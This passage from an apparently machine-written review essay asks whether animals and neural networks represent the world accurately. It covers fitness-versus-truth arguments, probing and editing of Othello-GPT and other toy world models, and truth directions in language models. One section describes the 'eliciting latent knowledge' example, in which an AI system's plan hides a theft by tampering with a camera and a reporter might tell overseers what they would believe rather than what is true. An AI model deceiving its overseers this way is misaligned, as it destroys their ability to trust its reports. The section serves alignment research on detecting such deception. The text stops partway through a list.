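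Robert Worden argues that an animal needs more accurate probabilities when more of its actions depend on the same facts. *The Requirement for Cognition, in an Equation* (2024) calculates an action's value by multiplying the probability of each state of the world by what the animal would gain from the action in that state, then adding the results. A single choice depends on one such sum, so an animal could get many of the probabilities wrong and still choose well. Each further action depends on a different combination of the same probabilities. If the actions are graded, such as how hard to push, three independent actions are enough to determine all four probabilities in a world with four states, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

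In *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, Worden (2024) responds to the Fitness Beats Truth theorem by arguing that fitness beats truth only where the choices are few and simple, as in the beetle's decision whether to mate. Choosing a territory is also a single simple decision, for which a short cut will do. Moving a body, however, takes a long series of graded muscle forces that all depend on the layout of the surrounding space, and a mistake can be fatal at any moment. Hoffman's side also appeals to movement. To support the view that usefulness comes first, *Fusions of Consciousness* quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who holds that a brain's main job is to get the body's parts where they should be. Worden accepts this premise but argues that doing the job well requires an accurate model of space.

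Worden's argument shows that the animal needs the information, but not that it must store it in a format that resembles space. An animal whose internal map doubled all vertical distances could move just as well if its motor system halved them. Worden replies that no distortion would make an animal more efficient and that most would hinder it. This is a reason to expect a faithful format, but it depends on how simple the rest of the brain has to be.

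The defenders' next argument is also about preserving relations. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) considered several kinds of structure that the world might have, including an order from less to more, and showed that almost none of the possible functions from states of the world to payoffs preserve it. For example, there are 256 ways to assign one of four payoffs to each of four amounts of food, and only 35 of them preserve the order, meaning that the payoff never falls as the amount rises. With ten amounts and ten payoffs, the share is about one in 100,000. They conclude that percepts shaped by payoffs won't preserve the structure of the world either.

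This count gives every payoff function equal weight, although in nature similar amounts of food usually have similar effects. The conclusion also assumes that percepts take on the structure of a single payoff function. *Interfacing consciousness*, a later statement of the theory, stresses that payoffs depend on the animal, its condition and its available actions as well as on the world. This dependence is meant to explain why payoffs don't mirror the world, but it also means one perceptual system has to serve many payoff functions. The depth of a stream matters differently to an animal depending on whether it wants to drink, cross or hide. No single payoff preserves the order of depths, but a code that supports all three decisions may have to distinguish most depths.

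### What next-word prediction has to keep apart

A language model is an extreme case of a system with many goals, because after training it must use the same fixed weights to predict the next word in a huge variety of contexts. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out exactly which differences between states of the world such a model must preserve. He calls the mix of contexts in training the model's task ecology. An encoding assigns a code to each state of the world, and several states may share the same code.

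Suppose a village shop is equally likely to be open or shut. In half of all contexts, the next word is "yes" with probability 0.9 if the shop is open and 0.1 if it is shut, and otherwise "no". In the other half, the next word does not depend on the shop. If a model merges the two states, its best prediction in the contexts that depend on the shop is a probability of 0.5 for each word, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A model that keeps the states apart has only 0.469 bits of uncertainty there. The difference of 0.531 bits applies in half of the contexts, so merging the states raises the model's average uncertainty by about 0.27 bits per word.

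The quantity 0.531 is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It is the uncertainty of their average minus the average of their uncertainties, and it is zero only if they are identical. Dalla Riva's theorem extends the calculation to any number of states:

lowest possible loss = unavoidable loss + average over contexts of Σₓ πₓ JSₓ.

The unavoidable loss is the uncertainty about the next word that would remain even if the state of the world were known. πₓ is the total probability of the states merged into code x, and JSₓ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence among their next-word probabilities. No term in the sum can be negative, so the extra loss is zero only if the states merged into each code have the same next-word probabilities in practically all training contexts. Dalla Riva calls an encoding that meets this condition ecologically veridical.

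This truth condition covers only distinctions that affect the training text. If no training text depends on the colour of the shop's back wall, merging a green wall with a white one doesn't make the model's predictions worse. States that no possible text could distinguish will stay merged however much text the model is trained on, although a robot with a camera might tell them apart. Adding new kinds of data can split merged states but can't justify merging states that the old data distinguished.

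Several encodings may have zero extra loss, because a model can distinguish states that it could merge without extra loss. The simplest such encoding makes every distinction that training supports and no others. Two models that reach this optimum on the same data therefore group the states in the same way. The distances between their codes can still differ, which fits the evidence that networks agree more on which items are neighbours than on how far apart they are.

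Real training may also favour simplicity over accuracy. Dalla Riva models this with a penalty of β for each bit of complexity. Keeping "open" and "shut" apart takes one bit and saves 0.27 bits, so the distinction survives only if β is below 0.27. If the shop mattered in just 1% of contexts, the saving would be 0.005 bits, and a much smaller penalty would erase the distinction. The model should therefore lose rare or barely predictive distinctions first, even if they are very important to people.

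The theorem is about the best predictions possible with a given encoding, and it doesn't show that ordinary training finds a good encoding. Dalla Riva gives a guarantee for finite data but describes it as mainly conceptual, because even 20 states can be grouped in about 52 trillion ways. The encoding is also defined by what the model's outputs distinguish, not by its activation states. Keeping states apart is only part of being accurate. A model could give every temperature its own code but scramble their order, as long as its later layers could unscramble it.

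This partly explains why the two sides reach opposite conclusions. When Hoffman and colleagues deny that perception is veridical, they usually mean that it doesn't preserve the world's structure. Dalla Riva's result is about distinctions, and it would hold for a large enough set of arbitrary icons.

### Brackets in small transformers

Dalla Riva tested the theory on very small transformers, for which he could calculate the relevant quantities. In one experiment, he trained models to predict the next piece of text in real programs written in Lisp, a language in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. He removed the brackets from some of the training code and varied the share that kept them. The training data had no labels showing whether the brackets in a passage matched.

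He then compared how well the models predicted intact passages and passages with shuffled brackets. The score is the difference between the two, so a model that predicts both equally well scores zero.

| Share of training code with brackets | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.002 |
| 10% | 0.46 |
| All | 0.78 |

The models became sensitive to a difference that nobody had taught them directly, and a small amount of relevant text was enough to produce more than half of the effect. Dalla Riva also simulated selection among models with different training mixes, in which models with better scores had more descendants. Over 25 generations, the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89.

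The result agrees with the theory but tests it only weakly. Almost any theory of learning would predict that a model trained without brackets would fail. Shuffling also creates unusual local sequences, such as a closing bracket where one rarely occurs, so a model could score well without tracking which brackets match. In a companion experiment, training included a symbol that marked each passage as balanced or unbalanced. Performance improved greatly, but Dalla Riva acknowledges that the symbol gave the models the answer.

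In another test, models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and did worse still on the Voynich manuscript, which is written in an undeciphered script. The models also disagreed with one another more as the texts became less familiar. The theory predicts this because training does not push models to agree on distinctions it never rewards, but most accounts of how networks generalize would predict it too.

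### Agents that must contain a world model

A language model in training only predicts, whereas an animal or a robot also acts. There is an old argument that successful action requires a model of the world. Feldman cites a well-known theorem that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of the parts it regulates. More recent proofs specify what an agent must be able to do for this conclusion to follow.

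In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent makes nearly the best possible decisions under a large enough range of changes to its surroundings, it must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The better its decisions, the more accurate the model has to be. The proof assumes that the agent's decisions don't alter its surroundings and that the changes include interventions on each relevant variable.

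*General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), by Richens, David Abel and colleagues, covers agents whose actions change the world. It assumes a world with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. The chance that an action leads from one state to another must stay the same over time. The agent receives goals that may have many steps, and its chance of achieving each one must be close to the best possible. Under these conditions, an observer can work out the probabilities that govern the world from the agent's choices alone.

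In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. A robot must push it ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens more than k times or that it opens at most k times. The "more than" goal succeeds 65% of the time if k is 6 but only 38% of the time if k is 7, so a good agent switches to "at most" when k reaches 7. An observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the estimate is more precise. An agent that chooses well among such goals for every action and state must therefore have information equivalent to a table of all these probabilities, even if nobody designed it to contain one.

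Richens and colleagues also proved that success at single-step goals doesn't imply a world model, because the agent then only needs to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work. This agrees with Worden's diagnosis of the territory games, in which each animal makes one simple choice.

These proofs don't refute the interface theory, because they assume that the agent observes the true state of the world, which Hoffman disputes. An agent that could see only icons might satisfy the conditions for a world made of icons and learn precisely how one icon leads to another. The conditions are also demanding, since real agents fail at many long tasks and rarely observe everything relevant. Because the observer recovers the model from the agent's choices, the proofs don't show where in a network the information is or whether a simple probe could read it from the activations.

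## Testing networks on worlds whose true state is known

The proofs by Richens and colleagues recover a world model from an agent's choices alone. To look for one in a network's activations, researchers need a complete record of the world's true state, which nobody has for ordinary text. They create small worlds, such as a board game or a simulated planet, and train a network on sequences of moves or positions without ever giving it the state itself. They then train a probe to read the state from the activations, and edit the activations until the probe's output is a different state. If the network's predictions change to match, this is evidence, which a probe alone can't provide, that the network uses the information.

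### Othello-GPT

The best-known example uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the network received neither the rules nor a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorized games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that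 began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with 25% for an untrained network.

The researchers then changed one square at a time, adjusting the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. If the new board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight highest-ranked moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors per board, or about one wrong move in 17 boards, since each wrong move counts as two errors. Without the edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors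 against the new board. For boards that no legal game could reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. An edit that changed only the probe's output would be unlikely to produce the correct legal moves so consistently.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT codes discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white.

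Suppose m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t is 1. A linear probe computes only weighted sums, and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product, but a nonlinear probe can compute it. The network's code suits its task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

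The new labels also made editing simpler. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer changed a square from "yours" to "mine" and left 0.10 errors per board, about as few as the step-by-step method did.

However, the network's internal board doesn't explain all its predictions. From about the middle of a game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a shortcut may be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked late in the game, so the network probably combines several methods.

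### What the input already gives away

A probe can also succeed because its target is easy to guess from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the score that the full input would allow. The result is

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello, the floor is the accuracy of a method that uses which player placed each disc but ignores later colour changes, the main rule of the game. That accuracy is 0.80 for black, white and empty. The ceiling is 1, because the moves fully determine the board. The linear black-and-white probe scored 0.74, which is below the floor, so its share of the gap between floor and ceiling is (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or −0.30. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92% of the gap above its own floor.

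Garg's method also changes how to interpret an early study of real places. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave the names of places, people and events to Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activations at the end of each name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probes succeeded with differently worded prompts. Many people took this as evidence that the models had learned a map.

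But the spelling of a place's name can hint at where it is. A town whose name ends in "-grad", for example, is probably in eastern Europe. Garg found that short strings of letters alone explained 61% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world and 46% for places in the United States. The published probes still explained 63–77% of the variance that spelling left unexplained, so spelling can't account for most of what they found. It can account for the results in New York City, where spelling explained 33% of the variance and the probes explained 22% for the smallest model and 36% for the largest, which is within the margin of error of the spelling estimate. The spelling estimates for real places are only approximate, though, and a better way of reading the names might raise them.

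### Beliefs about a hidden process

In Othello, the moves determine the state of the board, but in other settings an observer can often only work out the probability of each possible state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks trained to predict the next symbol represent these probabilities.

One of their examples is a process that repeats three steps: it produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point has to infer which step comes next. Let ηᵢ be the probability that the process is at step i. After symbol x, the ideal observer's new probability for step j is

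η′ⱼ = Σᵢ ηᵢ P(x, j | i) / P(x),

where P(x, j | i) is the chance that the process produces x and moves from step i to step j, and P(x) is the observer's overall probability of seeing x. At first each step has a probability of 1/3. If the observer sees a 1, it came either from the step that always produces 1, with weight 1/3, or from the random step, with weight 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. These add up to 1/2. Dividing by 1/2 gives a 2/3 chance that the random step comes next and a 1/3 chance that the cycle starts again with a 0.

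| Symbols seen | Next step gives 0 | Next step gives 1 | Next step is random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The observer makes the same prediction about the next symbol before seeing anything as after seeing a 1 and then a 0, but has different beliefs about the world's state. If the next symbol is a 1, the chance that a 0 follows is 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A network that merged the two beliefs would therefore make worse predictions one step later.

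Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. For another process with three hidden states, each symbol moves all possible beliefs into a smaller part of the triangle, and repeating this produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from a transformer's 64 activations to the three probabilities and recovered the fractal. A map fitted on only 20% of the inputs still worked for most inputs. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point in the centre.

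A third process produces two random digits and then a digit that depends on whether they differ. There are 36 possible beliefs about the state of this process, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the true distances between the beliefs (R² of 0.95), but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). So the network represented more about the future than the next symbol. The researchers found the whole pattern only when they combined all the layers.

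This is strong evidence about format, because the theory predicted a detailed pattern before anyone looked for it. The linear format was not inevitable, since a hand-built network solves the third task without it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves, have the same geometry. But Shai and colleagues didn't edit the beliefs, so they didn't test whether the network uses them to make predictions. Their processes also had only three to five hidden states.

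### Valid routes from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the pick-up and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides. Each sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained each network on the shortest routes, on the routes that were shortest after randomly changing the length of each street, or on random walks.

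All three networks almost always predicted a legal next turn, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that ignored the board and chose columns at random would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested longer sequences of turns, and counted a sequence as allowed by the network if the network gave each turn a probability above 1%. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination can be followed by exactly the same sequences. They scored such a pair 0 if they found a sequence that the network allowed after only one of the routes, and 1 otherwise. For routes that end in different states, they listed the shortest sequences possible from one state but not the other, and measured the share that the network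 also allowed from only that state.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same state treated alike | Differences between states found | Valid routes | Valid routes with detours on 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

To create detours, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones. Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of the first network's routes that were valid from 99% to 69%.

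They also reconstructed a map from routes generated by the network trained on random walks, adding false streets only when a route required them. Some streets on this map ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's mistakes.

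The score for treating the same state alike is strict, because a pair fails if even one sequence is wrong. The network trained on random walks failed half of these tests, so its map was incoherent by the researchers' standard. It still found a valid route in 74% of cases when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

The probe found the intersection at least 91% of the time even in the networks that did worst on these tests. Editing the location encoded in the networks would show whether they used it, but Vafa and colleagues scored only the outputs.

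Their scores also differed between two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games did well, but one that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games often treated identical boards differently and failed when the researchers forced unexpected moves. Expert players rarely make bad moves, so championship games contain few examples of what can follow one. This agrees with Dalla Riva's theorem that prediction preserves only the distinctions that matter in training.

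### Orbits with and without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in planets' positions.

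The researchers then briefly trained the network on 100 small new tasks, each with 100 examples. The correct answers were simple functions of the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). A network that had learned to track this state should give similar answers for orbits in similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

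The network also predicted forces poorly after training on examples of them. A program that searched for formulas to fit its predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state. The differing formulas are evidence that the network had no single law that it could easily apply to forces. They don't describe rules inside the network, because the search will fit some formula even to poor predictions.

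Vafa and colleagues tested networks on Othello by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1, training the networks on a few examples, and checking whether they gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving identical boards the same label and 0.62 for separating different boards. An untrained transformer did at least as well, scoring 0.71 and 0.84.

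Othello training did help with less arbitrary tasks. After further training to report which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It also did better at comparing the top and bottom halves of the board and at counting discs along the edges. Othello training therefore gave the network useful information about the board. It didn't help with random labels because they require a network to treat each board as a separate item, whereas counting discs benefits from a code for individual squares.

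*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure with orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were neighbours, so the network had to learn this. In the trained network, a linear probe of the symbols' codes recovered only 86% of the variance in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit became a blurred cloud.

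Liu and colleagues instead gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make the networks less sensitive to their own errors. The networks' internal codes then depended on how many past positions they received.

| Past positions | Variance in forces that a linear probe explained | Variance in ellipse measurements that a linear probe explained |
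|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions reveal the planet's current velocity. For short time steps, the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

The acceleration is proportional to the force, so a network that receives only two positions needs something close to the force. With 100 positions, a network can instead estimate the shape of the whole ellipse and continue along it. This gave more accurate long-range predictions because noise in any one position mattered less.

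These networks faced an easier problem than the original one because the sun's gravity was equally strong in every orbit. By the formula above, an accurate prediction and the two inputs together nearly determine the force, so the force probe may have succeeded largely because the networks predicted well. Still, the experiment shows that failing to find Newton's law doesn't mean a network has learned nothing accurate about orbits.

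### Evidence from larger and newer models

Most evidence about hidden structure in large models comes from open ones, because outsiders can read their activations. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an open model trained on ordinary text, for patterns like the triangle of beliefs. It found 13 candidate groups of features, and in a few of them a state's position within the pattern predicted text better than any single feature did. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, partly because features can form such a shape without representing beliefs. The clearest positive result for large models is still the world-scale map in Llama-2 after Garg's correction, but that model dates from 2023.

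Tests of commercial models rely on the models' answers. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of 450 positions of an orbiting planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor. These models date from 2025, and newer ones might recognize the problem.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models can work out the layout of an unfamiliar space from a random walk through it and then use that layout in a new task. Reasoning models in the GPT-5 and Gemini families did better than open models, especially when the space was a line, but they still struggled. Hints about the layout improved their performance, so part of the difficulty was finding the layout.

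More recent language models can write runnable programs that explicitly represent a situation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 134 valid programs for games, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference solution, and the main difference was added structure. But when all five models departed from the reference on the same game, the game probably had several reasonable descriptions, so a mismatch is not always an error. A program that a model writes also needn't resemble the model's activations.

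### World models and collections of rules

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), interpretability researchers increasingly use "world model" to mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. By this definition, even the taxi networks have a partial world model, because a probe can usually find the intersection. Vafa and colleagues also require that a network's predictions depend on the state in a consistent way and that the network be able to use the state in new tasks.

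A network could instead have many narrow rules that together are enough for its training task. One rule might label the disc on C4 "mine" after a certain pair of moves, and hundreds of others might cover other cases. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that describes Othello-GPT as having such a "bag of heuristics". This is compatible with the editing results, because narrow rules could produce a board that later layers use, and editing that board doesn't test how the network computed it.

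Unusual cases provide better evidence. A driver who knows the map can still find a route after an unexpected turn, but rules learned only from shortest routes may not cover a street that no shortest route would use. The networks trained on shortest routes failed in this way, while the one trained on random walks mostly succeeded. Othello-GPT's correct predictions for unreachable boards are also hard to explain with rules that link particular move sequences directly to legal moves.

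*MetaOthello* suggests a further test, in which the same moves lead to different boards under different rules. Always matching the same moves to the same board would give the wrong board in some games, so a network would also have to represent which rules apply. Researchers could edit that information and check whether the network's representation of the whole board changes to match.

There may be no sharp boundary between the two explanations. With enough narrow rules, a network could behave correctly in every case that anyone tests. The practical difference would then be how much training it needs when the world changes, since one general rule can cover cases that a network with many narrow rules would have to learn separately.

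### Accurate codes in unfamiliar formats

Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" or "yours". If the player to move is also encoded, this code contains the same information as one for black and white discs, but its geometry is different. When two positions have the same discs but different players to move, a code for colours alone represents them identically, while a code for "mine" and "yours" differs on every occupied square. The distances between positions could therefore be quite different for the network and for a person who remembered the board by colour, even if neither made mistakes about the board.

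Likewise, a network that tracks ellipses and one that tracks forces can both predict where a planet will go, but they may group orbits differently, and a probe for one description can miss the other. The black-and-white probe scored poorly because of the labels the researchers chose, not because the network was inaccurate. The tests by Vafa and colleagues avoid this problem because they depend on which states a network treats as the same, not on how it encodes them.

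An unfamiliar format may still resemble a person's. Othello players may well think in terms of their own discs and their opponent's, even though black and white are the most obvious labels for someone describing the board from outside. Physicists use both ellipses and forces. None of these studies compared the networks with people, which would require players to judge how similar positions are, including pairs that differ only in whose turn it is.

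## Whether language models mark statements as true

Language models are trained on text that includes misconceptions, lies and fiction, whereas the moves in an Othello game are always consistent with the board. A language model could have an internal state that separates true statements from false ones. The state could instead separate statements people would believe from those they would reject, or common wordings from rare ones. All three would give the same result for "Paris is in France", but a state that tracks truth and one that tracks human belief would give different results where people are mistaken.

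### The tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible plan of action, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Under one plan the diamond disappears, but a fake picture in front of the camera still shows it. To predict that footage, the system needs information about the tampering that the people watching don't have.

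The designers could train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions from the system's internal states, using simple cases in which people know the answers. Two quite different reporters would pass this training:

- A direct translator converts the system's state into human terms. If the state records what is at each point in the vault, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and names the place.
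- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

The translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every case that people understand, so the training gives no reason to expect the translator rather than the simulator. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator fits better because it copies the mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a pair of cases that would identify a simulator. The footage is identical in both, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other, so a human simulator has to give the same answer for both.

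A truth probe is a reporter of this kind. Researchers train it on statements that people have labelled, so it may pick up either a state that represents what is true or one that represents what the labellers would call true.

### Two ways to find a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a very simple probe. They averaged a network's activation states for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference:

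θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

When the states are centred around zero, a new statement with state x counts as true if θ·x is positive. The more common method, logistic regression, finds the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. This direction may be tilted away from the one along which the network encodes truth, to avoid interference from another feature.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels. They answered each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They subtracted the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply read off the last word. The probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes the average of

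[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one answer is right. The second stops the probe from always giving both answers a probability of 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

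The first two rows have the same loss, so the method finds two groups but doesn't identify which one is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling of the groups gave the higher accuracy. Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered examples had much the same effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

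The loss does not refer to truth. A probe that gives "Yes" a probability of 1 for questions about cities and "No" a probability of 1 for all other questions has zero loss, although it carries no information about which answers are right. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised this problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired states, which is the wording of the answer, but the next most prominent difference need not be truth. A human simulator would also have a low loss, because a person who accepts one answer normally rejects the other.

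### Negation

Probes trained with labels had problems too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on a version of Meta's LLaMA with statements about six topics, including animals, cities and companies. The probes correctly classified 81–83% of true and false scientific statements, but only 37–41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated scientific statements to only 53–60%. The scores below 50% suggest the probes had found something that accompanies truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. It could be how closely the words are associated, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are related whether or not the sentence is negated.

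Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that the direction merely separates likely text from unlikely text. The truth of plain statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, but for negated statements the correlation was −0.63. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in data with a negative correlation like this. But in the two larger models, probes trained only on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers recognized correct Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

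Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the trouble with negation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In their account, a statement's state is roughly

topic average + τg + τsh,

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g marks truth in general, while h reverses under negation. True and false plain statements therefore differ along g + h, and negated ones along g − h. The dot product of these two directions is

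(g + h)·(g − h) = ‖g‖² − ‖h‖².

If h is longer than g, a probe trained on plain statements tends to label true negated statements false and false ones true. If they are equally long, the directions for plain and negated statements are at right angles, and the probe learns nothing useful about negated statements. If g is longer, the probe also works on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had seen all three relations in successive layers of one network, where the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were first opposite, then at right angles and finally aligned. Training on both kinds of statement separates g from h. A classifier built this way in *Truth is universal* distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy.

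The direction also works after some retraining of the network. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction fitted once on Qwen3-32B separated true from false statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of it, with AUCs from 0.94 to 1.00. AUC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. But in the typical version, a threshold strict enough to accept only 1% of false statements accepted only half of the true ones.

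### Editing the direction

To test whether networks use the direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the states for false statements about Spanish words or subtracted it from the states for true ones, then had the network label each statement true or false. In the table, 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the network labelled a false statement true as confidently as it did a true one, or the reverse.

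| Direction from | 13B model, false to true | 13B model, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B model, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements, consistency method | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

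The first three directions classify these statements about equally well, but their effects differ greatly, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has found what the network uses. The edits are harder to interpret because the direction in the last row, which came from text with no factual content, also changed many labels. This may be because truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark note that their simple statements can't separate what is true from what most people believe.

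### Conditions for belief

Even a direction that the network uses might not deserve to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state is usually right about matters on which the network could be expected to have information.
- Coherence: the values for related statements fit together, so that a statement and its negation don't both count as true.
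- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across topics and kinds of statement.
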